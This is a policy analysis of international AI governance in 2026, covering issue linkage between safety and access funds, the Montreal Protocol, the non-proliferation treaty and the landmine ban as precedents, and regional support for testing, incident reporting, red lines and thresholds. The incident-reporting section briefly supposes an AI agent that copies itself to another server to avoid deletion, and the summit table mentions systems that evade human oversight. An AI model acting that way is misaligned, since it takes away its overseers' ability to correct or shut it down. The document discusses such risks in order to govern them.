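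A third reply questions the motives for restricting access. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, Pakistan's warning about "gatekeeping" reflected a fear that a few countries or companies would control access to the technology. The suspicion is reasonable, since keeping their models closed would also help companies keep their customers. But a danger can be real even when the motives for a restriction are mixed. A government could address the suspicion by letting experts from several regions see the evidence for a restriction and by applying the same limit to its own companies.

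The security objection therefore holds for open release of models with dangerous capabilities, wherever the developer is. A download is as hard to reverse in Norway as in Nigeria, so the objection supports limits on what developers release to everyone and gives no reason to single out poor countries. The objection is weaker against the small computing centres that the Global Fund would support, because they could not train a leading model. Someone could still use them to run a downloaded model for harm, since running a model takes much less computing power than training one, but that person could already rent computers elsewhere.

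## Whether different priorities prevent agreement on catastrophic risk

Governments put capacity-building first in the UN's 2026 call, and hardly any of them mentioned loss of control in Geneva. A pessimist could build an argument on these facts:

1. A coalition against catastrophic risk needs members that rank the problem high.
2. Most governments rank something else first.
3. Therefore no broad coalition on catastrophic risk will form.

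The second premise is probably true but uninformative, because a government that ranks catastrophic risk second and one that ranks it last both rank something else first. The UN's form had no box for catastrophes, so it cannot be used to distinguish between the two.

Governments can support an agreement without making its subject a priority. They already belong to hundreds of agreements on subjects that none of them would put first. How much a government must care about a risk depends on what the measure requires. A government preoccupied with debt can still report serious AI accidents to other countries, since this takes only a few officials. It would have to care much more to turn away a $10 billion data centre. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026), a report from the Geneva Graduate Institute, similarly finds near-term cooperation most feasible on capacity-building, incident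 reporting and a shared vocabulary of risk, none of which requires states to share sensitive details or computing power. However, a government that hardly cares may agree to such measures and then never hire the officials to carry them out.

Whether different priorities prevent agreement on catastrophic risk depends on how broad the agreement must be. Some measures need support only from the states that host advanced AI developers. If the United States and China, which have most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, both required their developers to test for a certain danger, the tests would cover most of the relevant systems, even if the other 191 UN members had different priorities. But reluctance from those two governments would be enough to prevent such an agreement.

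There are some signs of agreement between the United States and China. *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by the Indian think tank Strategic Foresight Group, compares the United States, China, the European Union and five other powers. It finds that their approaches to the most severe risks are increasingly complementary, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026). In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Neither sign is strong, because similar domestic rules do not commit two rivals to a joint agreement, and both governments would want to keep AI from terrorists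 even if they refused every limit on their own developers.

### Trading safety for access

If a measure needs the support of reluctant governments, negotiators can offer them something they want more. This is called issue linkage, which means settling two questions in one bargain so that parties who care about different things can both gain. In the following invented example, bloc A consists of rich countries worried about catastrophic risk, and bloc B consists of developing countries that want access to AI. The numbers are each bloc's gain or loss compared with no agreement.

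| | Bloc A | Bloc B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety agreement | +6 | −1 |
| Access fund | −3 | +4 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

Bloc B would reject the safety agreement by itself, because it would lose more from inspections and restrictions than it expects to gain. Bloc A would reject the fund by itself, because it has to provide the money. Each bloc gains 3 from a package of both, although their priorities have not changed.

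The trade works only if bloc B must join the safety agreement to get the fund. If it can have the fund anyway, it will keep its 4 points and refuse to lose one by joining. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) describes this as joining a public good to a club good. A lower risk of an engineered pandemic is a public good because it also protects countries that did nothing to reduce it. A place in a shared computing centre is a club good because members can keep outsiders out. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) suggests making access to AI conditional on taking part in international safety efforts.

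The order of negotiations also matters. In Conconi's model, countries that export polluting goods want a free-trade deal before any talks on pollution, because it strengthens their position in those talks. Developing countries may have a similar reason to settle access to AI before negotiating on safety. The UN may already be moving towards this order, since the Geneva co-chairs' summary emphasises access over safety. Rich countries that financed access separately would do some good, but they would have less to offer in safety negotiations.

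### What kind of access to offer

Now suppose the fund also spreads dangerous capabilities, for example by paying for powerful models that anyone can download and alter, and that this lowers bloc A's total by another 4, to 6 − 3 − 4 = −1. Bloc A then rejects the package, as it would for any added danger that lowered its total by more than 3. Bloc B would still gain 3 in this calculation, which leaves out that a pathogen would reach its people too.

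The negotiators could save the deal by changing what the fund buys. Suppose they drop the downloadable models and keep training, data in neglected languages, small computing centres and laboratories that test AI. Bloc B then values the fund at 3 instead of 4, and the added danger to bloc A falls from 4 to 1. Both blocs end up with +2. The best things to offer are therefore ones that recipients value highly and that add little danger, and these need not be the most advanced technology.

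However, recipients may not value the safest options much. A foreign company can better control how a model is used if it keeps the model on its own servers, but that leaves users with the dependence that many developing countries want to escape. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could break their promises and leave recipients worse off than if they had never planned around the help. Money carries less of this danger, but it does not give a country a say in how companies build AI.

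Testing laboratories avoid most of the conflict. They protect a country from bad products and can also help check whether other countries are keeping to the safety agreement. Sharing technology is riskier with states close to the front of AI development. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which such sharing narrows the gap and encourages the lagging state to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. This is a reason for caution with a country that could nearly train a leading model itself, but it hardly applies to a country like Malawi.

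### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The closest precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. By June 1990 it had about 60 parties, accounting for over 90% of production and consumption of the chemicals, but a hundred UN members had not joined. Two of these, evidently China and India, had over a third of the world's people. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the head of the UN's environment programme told the meeting in London that such nations "required incentives" to industrialise without the chemicals.

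Under the bargain, as Dialogue Earth describes it, developed countries would stop using CFCs, the main group of ozone-depleting chemicals, in the 1990s, and developing countries would follow ten years later. Developed countries would also pay into a fund to help developing countries switch to safer alternatives. A year after the London meeting, China announced that it would join and the parties raised the fund to $200 million, the British government told parliament (Hansard, 1991). China could join without putting the ozone layer ahead of economic growth, as long as it was satisfied that protecting the ozone layer would not slow growth too much.

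Both sides largely kept their promises. Every country is now a party, and the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Dialogue Earth puts the fund's payments to Chinese companies at more than $1 billion.

Rich countries have become less generous recently. In 2023 the parties agreed on nearly $1 billion for three years, the largest amount ever, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023). In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million was new money. An expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the fund will have between 41% and 57% of the estimated need. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates objected that the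 sum did not reflect real needs. The treaty has held so far, and almost all parties have met their first targets for a newer group of chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

AI negotiators could not simply copy this arrangement. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the fund and the rules on sharing technology with much of the protocol's success, but argues against treating it as a general model. The fund pays the extra cost of complying, which a refrigerator factory can calculate from the prices of a new gas and new machinery. Nobody can yet put a price on what a country gives up by restricting AI. The protocol also limited trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive. One major contributor insisted in 1990 that the fund should set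 no precedent for other negotiations.

The ozone fund paid directly for safety, since each factory it converted stopped using the harmful gas. An AI fund could do something similar by paying for testing laboratories. If it paid for general computing power instead, it would earn goodwill without directly improving safety.

### The nuclear bargain and the landmine ban

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles an AI deal in a more worrying way, because the benefit it offered was itself dangerous. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they could have peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Dennis and colleagues treat the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, a forerunner of this bargain, as a possible model for AI.

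Nearly every state joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than many experts feared in the 1960s. Members received help with power stations, medicine and farming. The treaty's five nuclear powers have only partly kept their promise to disarm. They dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but none has given up its weapons, and other members have complained about this for decades.

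In 1974 India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries then tightened their export rules, and some developing countries felt that the suppliers were taking back part of what the treaty had promised them. An AI agreement could lead to similar misuse and similar disputes over access. It would also be harder to inspect, because inspectors can find missing uranium by weighing a country's stock and checking it against its records, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place.

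The 1997 landmine treaty shows that states can agree to ban a weapon without the major powers. Canada, Norway, Austria and other small and medium-sized states negotiated it with a global network of campaigners, while the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty contains little issue linkage. Members gave up one weapon, and those that could afford it promised to help others clear mines and care for the injured. According to MAG, a charity that clears mines, the treaty inspired a similar ban on cluster bombs in 2008.

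Its results are mixed. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that in 2025 teams cleared 163 square kilometres of land and destroyed 115,000 mines, but some European states withdrew from the treaty. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people that year, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use and production of mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) points mainly to the civil war in Myanmar, and to Syria.

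According to the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, experts who met in Geneva during the Global Dialogue cited the landmine campaign as an example of how smaller states and civil society can contain extreme risks. The landmine model suits bans on how governments use AI at home better than limits on what the leading developers build. A country that stops laying mines makes its own fields safer, whatever Russia does. But if fifty countries banned a dangerous kind of AI system and the United States and China kept building it, people in those fifty countries would be almost as exposed as before.

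### Three objections to linkage

Some evidence from outside environmental policy supports linkage. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) compared successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers of trade concessions substantially raised the chance of agreement. But few of those talks can have resembled a UN meeting of more than a hundred governments.

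One objection is that governments break promises. In the original example, bloc B loses 1 for certain and gains 4 only if the money arrives, so it should sign if it thinks the chance of payment is above 25%. Bloc A pays 3 and gains 6 only if bloc B keeps to the safety terms, so it should sign if it thinks the chance of compliance is above 50%. Bloc A therefore needs more reassurance than bloc B, and would probably insist on inspections and paying in instalments.

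Threatening to stop the instalments may help less than one would expect. Conconi describes a result from economic theory that if two countries are alike and two issues are alike, punishing a breach on one issue with penalties on the other achieves nothing, because a country that expects to lose both benefits may as well cheat on both. Blocs A and B are not alike, so the threat could have some force, but stopping the money might also close the laboratory that was checking for dangerous systems.

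A second objection is that the safety terms become weaker as negotiators seek wording everyone can accept. Chatham House makes this criticism of UN consensus in general, which risks reducing an AI text to the lowest common denominator. If compulsory inspections became voluntary reports, and bloc A's gain from the safety agreement fell from 6 to 2, the whole package would leave it at −1, but its leaders might sign anyway to avoid going home with nothing. Trade agreements show how negotiators can settle on weak terms. Conconi cites a comparison of 14 EU and 14 US agreements in which the EU's contained almost four times as many provisions on subjects beyond world trade rules, such as labour and the environment, but many of the EU's obligations were not legally enforceable.

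Bloc B can also hold out for a larger fund once it knows that bloc A gains 3 from the package, and can expect to get it, up to the point where bloc A has nothing left to gain. If bloc B consists of a hundred governments, each has a reason to sign last. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-known linkage proposals of their time looked like attempts to carry bargaining or veto power from one subject into another.

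Negotiators can limit this by announcing the price in advance. In 1990 Britain offered the ozone fund at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined the protocol. The larger countries outside the protocol could see that joining would bring in more money, but the offer gave them no reason to expect more than $15 million. A published formula works best when costs are easy to measure, which was another advantage the ozone negotiators had.

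These objections favour small packages. Each added subject or country slows talks, and Conconi thinks this helps to explain why linkage is more common in regional agreements than in global ones. A deal that combined safety testing with help in carrying it out would be easier to conclude than one that also covered tax, trade and patents.

### A few capable states or everyone

A coalition of the states with the most advanced AI would avoid much of this bargaining. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a staged plan starting with the United States and China. They would first monitor AI development and exchange information, then make voluntary commitments, then accept limits that each can verify, and finally put these into a formal agreement with other countries. Fewer governments would have to agree, and fewer inspectors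 would see commercial and military secrets. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that if these two countries adopted an agreement, others would have a powerful incentive to sign.

The main obstacle is that the two are rivals. Tanner and colleagues describe a widening divide between them at the 2026 summits, where each was gathering its own partners. If they cannot agree, a small coalition has no advantage over a large one.

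If the two countries capped the size of the AI systems their companies may train, a company that disliked the cap could move its chips and engineers to a third country, which would gain investment by staying outside the agreement. Stricter limits would increase that gain. The coalition would therefore have to add members before much of the industry moved, and governments that had no part in writing the rules might demand large concessions for accepting them.

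Supporters of a universal agreement start from those governments. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) accept that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN can deal with sovereignty, fairness and safety in one place. They propose a single "Roadmap" that would combine a common way to test the most advanced models with access to computing power and rules that work across borders. The Roadmap is issue linkage on a large scale, so all three objections apply to it. Oweke explains that many countries insist on the UN anyway because they are still trying to correct international tax and debt rules that others wrote, and would rather help write the AI rules now than repeat the experience.

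States that buy AI also have some bargaining power. Strategic Foresight Group argues that countries with large markets can refuse systems that do not meet their safety conditions, even if they build no advanced models themselves. Brazil, South Africa and South Korea could do this together without waiting for the United States or China. Such conditions would cover products that a company sells, but not a dangerous system that it trains and runs only for itself.

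The best choice of members depends on who could cause the harm. For limits on the most advanced systems, a small coalition is the more realistic start, if others can join later on terms they know in advance and have helped to shape. The ozone agreement grew in much this way. Its early members accounted for over 90% of the problem, and they then paid others to join. The United States and China together have a similar share of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, but they have not yet formed such a coalition.

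## Which catastrophic-risk measures have support in several regions

Governments in all five UN regional groups have backed shared scientific assessment of AI, and support for common testing and incident reporting is nearly as wide. Few have asked for red lines on civilian AI, and hardly any want binding limits on how far or how fast companies may develop it. Much of the evidence comes from the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the Geneva session on safety on 7 July 2026. Only thirteen governments spoke at that session, so the evidence for a region may be a single minister's speech.

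### Shared scientific assessment

In a shared assessment, experts from many countries agree on what is known about AI's abilities and dangers, and leave policy to governments. The UN's Scientific Panel covers AI as a whole. The International AI Safety Report, for which Britain provides the secretariat, focuses on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose systems.

The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In Geneva, Bangladesh wanted rules supported by an "independent global evidence base", Latvia asked for something similar, and Namibia's minister praised the Panel's work. The coalition MAP-AI asked the Dialogue to build on that work in the submission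 by CCG and GNI (2026).

The United States is the main objector. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote. CSIS also describes a disagreement among supporters, with many Western governments wanting experts chosen on merit and many in the Global South stressing the right of states to shape the Panel.

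A state without AI companies pays almost nothing for this measure. It needs a few officials who can read the report and explain what it means for the country's hospitals or power grid. But an assessment doesn't prevent harm by itself, because no government has to act on its warnings. According to the UN Office at Geneva, the Panel warned of catastrophic harm from AI itself or from people who misuse it.

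### Incident reporting

Incident reporting means companies, users or regulators record serious AI failures and share the records with other countries. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry told the Geneva session that several monitors already track failures, but that nobody is legally required to report to them. If a system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere may not hear about it before the same system fails in their own country.

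Latvia described how developers gathering data for an open European language model had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network, with no channel for warning other developers about the poisoned data. It asked for minimum common rules on reporting such cases. Costa Rica wants countries' reporting systems to work together before the 2027 Dialogue, and Cambodia had asked for shared monitoring a day earlier. The G7 leaders also discussed incident sharing in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. Strategic Foresight Group's comparison of eight powers found convergence on incident reporting too, the Friedrich Ebert Foundation reports. South Africa was one of the eight, but the finding is about policy and doesn't show that an African government requested incident reporting.

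Nobody in the session objected. Disagreement is more likely over what to report and who must report it. The Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras wants ordinary people to be able to file reports. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wants reports to record who was harmed as well as which model was involved. For catastrophic risk, the most useful reports would be about near misses, such as an agent that copies itself to another server before an engineer deletes it. The developer may be the only one who knows about such an incident and has an obvious reason not to report it, so a voluntary system would probably miss many such cases.

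A small state would need an office to receive reports, and contacts in its banks and clinics who know when to call that office. This would be a significant cost for a poor country, and eTrade for all says that developing countries need help with it. But such a state would receive many more warnings than it sent, mostly about foreign systems it cannot inspect.

### Common testing of advanced models

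Common testing means laboratories in different countries use comparable methods, so regulators in one country can rely on results from another. Britain chairs an international network of government institutes that develop such methods. In one joint exercise, countries used the same method to test language models in different languages, then compared the results.

France wanted governments to jointly address the independent evaluation of models before release. Germany said it is setting up an institute to evaluate advanced systems, and Singapore said it is working with international standards bodies on a common method for testing generative AI, according to the United Nations transcript of the government plenary. Chile proposed a network of "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI under supervision and common rules, and Thailand offered to serve as a sandbox.

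Countries disagree about who should write the tests. Pakistan told the safety session that a few states and firms set the benchmarks, which would result in "standards that are exported rather than shared". It wants the UN to develop them and to see help for countries that cannot check a company's assurances. Australia would rather build on existing work, including standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

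Even when rules use an agreed term, they can require different things. A representative of the Indian technology company Infosys described trying to match rules from different frameworks automatically. In the ISO standard, "transparency" meant that a company must be able to explain its model, while in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence, so a company could meet one requirement and fail the other.

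The head of the World Meteorological Organization offered weather forecasting as an example to follow, because forecasters earn trust by comparing their predictions with the weather that follows. This method works for an AI system that predicts floods, but it works badly for catastrophic risk because testers shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to check their results. They have to look for warning signs instead, such as an AI model that helps a novice with the hardest steps in making a pathogen.

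For a state without AI companies, testing would cost more than assessment or reporting because it would require engineers, computing power and access to closed models. Sharing a laboratory would reduce the cost. If ten small states ran one with 20 engineers, each would pay for only two.

### Red lines

Civil society groups have requested red lines on uses ranging from mass surveillance to AI that helps make biological weapons. The best-known appeal is the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the Scientific Panel, announced at the General Assembly. It urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but with a few weeks left they have not done so. More than 200 public figures and 70 organisations had signed at its launch, including former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. The former presidents signed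 as individuals, so the call is not evidence of what Ireland or Colombia would accept.

Guterres made red lines one of four priorities in Geneva, but according to the United Nations transcript, he used the term for human rights and for decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. He addressed the most advanced systems under a different priority, safety, and asked for common baselines and common ways to verify risks. A government that endorses the UN's "red lines" may therefore have no view on banning dangerous capabilities.

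Civil society groups and the UN human rights office held their own session on red lines. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants wanted red lines to reflect the knowledge of affected communities. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, also wanted everyone to help set them. Among governments, Eswatini came close to calling for a red line when it said that AI systems must not regulate themselves, and EU law already bans some uses of AI. Governments have gone much further on autonomous weapons, with 164 voting for the 2025 resolution.

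A red line would require little change in a country that builds no advanced AI, unless its police used a banned system. The countries where the developers are based would have to do most of the enforcing.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

Crossing a red line is forbidden, but crossing a risk or capability threshold may only require a developer to run more tests or tell a regulator.

The best evidence of wide support is from May 2024, when 27 governments promised in Seoul to work on thresholds for severe risk. There has been little follow-up in the UN. None of the thirteen governments in the Geneva safety session asked for a shared threshold. A Panel member from Australia's national research agency, speaking as a scientist, did ask for one, saying that no one should deploy a system whose risk exceeds the level set by the government. Concordia AI suggested safety standards that become stricter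 as agents become more autonomous, similar to the 0-to-5 levels for self-driving cars.

Some governments have their own ways of singling out advanced models, with very different consequences for developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must then evaluate it and report serious incidents. Tanner and colleagues report that a US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but do not have to.

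Computing power is easy to measure but indicates danger only roughly, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. A threshold based on capability measures danger more directly but depends on good tests, so governments would probably need common testing first. For a country without AI developers, the main drawback would be a longer wait for some products.

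### Binding limits on development

A binding limit would cap the size or capability of AI systems, or the pace of their development. Several governments have asked for binding rules of some kind, which is a much broader request. Bangladesh wanted "binding legal obligations", but also regulation friendly to innovation. Mali asked for clear international rules that respect the rights of developing countries. Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work towards a study of a global AI treaty, which is well short of proposing one. Lithuania promoted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that doesn't cap development.

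In September 2026, Pakistan conditionally supported a slowdown, the closest any of these governments has come to backing a limit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the Geneva plenary that leaders of top AI companies say they would like to slow down but cannot because of competition. He wanted international pressure to make them advance at a safe pace.

Ethiopia and Indonesia opposed identical rules for every country, and Indonesia summed up its position as "capacity before compliance". This objection is to duties that a poor state could not carry out, so it is weaker against a cap on the largest training projects, which would bind companies in very few countries. A cap could still harm other countries. If it delayed a good diagnostic system by two years, a country with few doctors might lose more than a rich one. The country with few doctors might also lose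 the chance to host a large data centre.

### What governments signed at the summits

The four summit declarations are a useful check on the speeches, because each government had to accept a common text.

| Declaration | Governments | Who signed | On severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | All five regional groups, including the United States and China | Potential for "catastrophic" harm, deliberate or unintentional |
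| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 | All five groups, including the United States but not China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight; work on thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | China, but not the United States or Britain | No mention of catastrophe; praise for the earlier summits' work on safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 | At least 54 countries outside the OECD | Safe and trusted AI as one of the summit's seven themes |

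Twenty-five governments, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile, India, Indonesia and the Philippines, signed both of the first two texts. This is good evidence that governments outside the West can accept explicit language on severe risk. It is weaker evidence about whole regions, since the hosts chose whom to invite. Ukraine was the only signatory from the Eastern European group both times, but this doesn't show that the rest of the group would have refused.

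The language became weaker as more governments signed. This may be partly because larger groups agree on less, but the hosts had also changed the agenda. Refusals to sign can have opposite meanings. Britain declined to sign in Paris partly because it thought the text did too little on national security, while CSIS treats the American refusal as a step towards rejecting global governance.

The New Delhi summit's declaration also reveals little about its host's views. Few national leaders have described loss of control at a summit as plainly as Prime Minister Narendra Modi did there. He described a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the world's resources. He concluded that AI needs clear human values and asked for "glass box" safety rules that people can see and verify, according to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance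 Morning Session Part 1* (2026).

### The position of the United States

The United States supported the Bletchley and Seoul texts under President Biden. At the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS reports that he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". The United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue in New York the next day.

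The United States took part in the Dialogue, although some accounts describe it as absent. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in a White House office, spoke in Geneva on 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. Strickland called voluntary cooperation between government and industry "the only AI security approach agile enough" to keep up with the technology, and offered partner countries American AI, from chips to applications.

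The United States seems willing to test models for dangers and exchange information, as long as no international body directs the work and companies can refuse. By May 2026, the US government had agreements with five leading developers to evaluate models before release, according to Tanner and colleagues. The June executive order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

The position on binding international rules had not softened by late autumn. In November 2026, the United States and Russia both resisted a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their resistance is only indirect evidence on civilian AI, since the talks concerned weapons, but it is consistent with the speech in Geneva.

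### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the partnership on chip and mineral supplies, is the main group that the United States has built instead. Its December 2025 declaration is nonbinding. Ten partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, Chile and Costa Rica. At a summit in Washington that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

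Countries can join Pax Silica without sharing the American view of safety. Costa Rica wants common incident reporting, Chile wants shared testing, and Germany is building a testing institute. For these countries, Pax Silica seems to be mostly about trade and investment.

One of its projects could still be useful for safety. The State Department plans to pay for a system that verifies the origin of chips and minerals so that they clear customs faster, starting with a pilot in Panama. Any future limit on AI development would require inspectors to know where large numbers of advanced chips had gone. The American plan is not intended for that purpose, and members might object to using it that way.

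### What middle powers and the 2027 co-chairs could combine

Middle powers are countries with some influence over AI, but less than the United States or China. Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 2* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister said in New Delhi that they need more than a choice "between a hegemon and a hyperscaler", meaning a dominant state and a giant cloud company. They could start with a common form for reporting incidents and shared tests in many languages. Funding regional laboratories would give poorer countries a reason to join. None of this requires a treaty, and the United States could take part voluntarily.

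The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, are well placed to propose such a package. South Korea hosted the summit that produced the promise on thresholds, has its own AI law and was an early member of Pax Silica. Saint Kitts and Nevis is a small island state that will buy AI rather than build the leading models, so it may more easily persuade governments that suspect safety rules are meant to protect the countries ahead of them in AI. However, co-chairs run the talks for everyone and cannot simply promote their own governments' wishes.

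It is not clear that either government wants to use the role this way. South Korea's minister told the New Delhi summit that the Seoul commitments were giving way to "tangible action", but spoke mainly about the economy and did not mention thresholds. Saint Kitts and Nevis's priorities on severe risk are even harder to judge. China supports rules made through the UN, but its statements are too general to show which of the six measures it would accept. Time is also short because, as Tanner and colleagues point out, the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more.

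A package of reports and tests could show that a model was dangerous, but the government with authority over the developer would still have to make the hardest decision, which is whether to stop it.

In the table below, "asked" means at least one government requested or endorsed the measure. "Indirect" means a government asked for a goal the measure would help achieve, or has a related rule at home. "Others only" means the measure had support only from outside government. The row on red lines excludes autonomous weapons.

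| Measure | African | Asia-Pacific | Eastern European | Latin American and Caribbean | Western European and Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Asked: Namibia | Asked: Bangladesh | Asked: Latvia | Asked: Costa Rica | Asked: Britain, Spain; United States opposed |
| Incident reporting | **No evidence** | Asked: Cambodia | Asked: Latvia | Asked: Costa Rica | Indirect: discussed by G7 leaders |
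| Common testing | Indirect: Kenya, Zambia | Asked: Singapore | Asked: Latvia | Asked: Chile, Costa Rica | Asked: Britain, France |
| Red lines | Indirect: Eswatini | Others only: Concordia AI | Indirect: EU law | **No evidence** | Indirect: EU law |
| Thresholds | Signed in Seoul: 3 | Signed in Seoul: 8 | Signed in Seoul: 1 | Signed in Seoul: 2 | Signed in Seoul: 13 |
| Binding limits on development | Indirect: Mali | Indirect: Pakistan, Bangladesh, Bahrain | **No evidence** | **No evidence** | Others only: Future of Life Institute; United States opposed |
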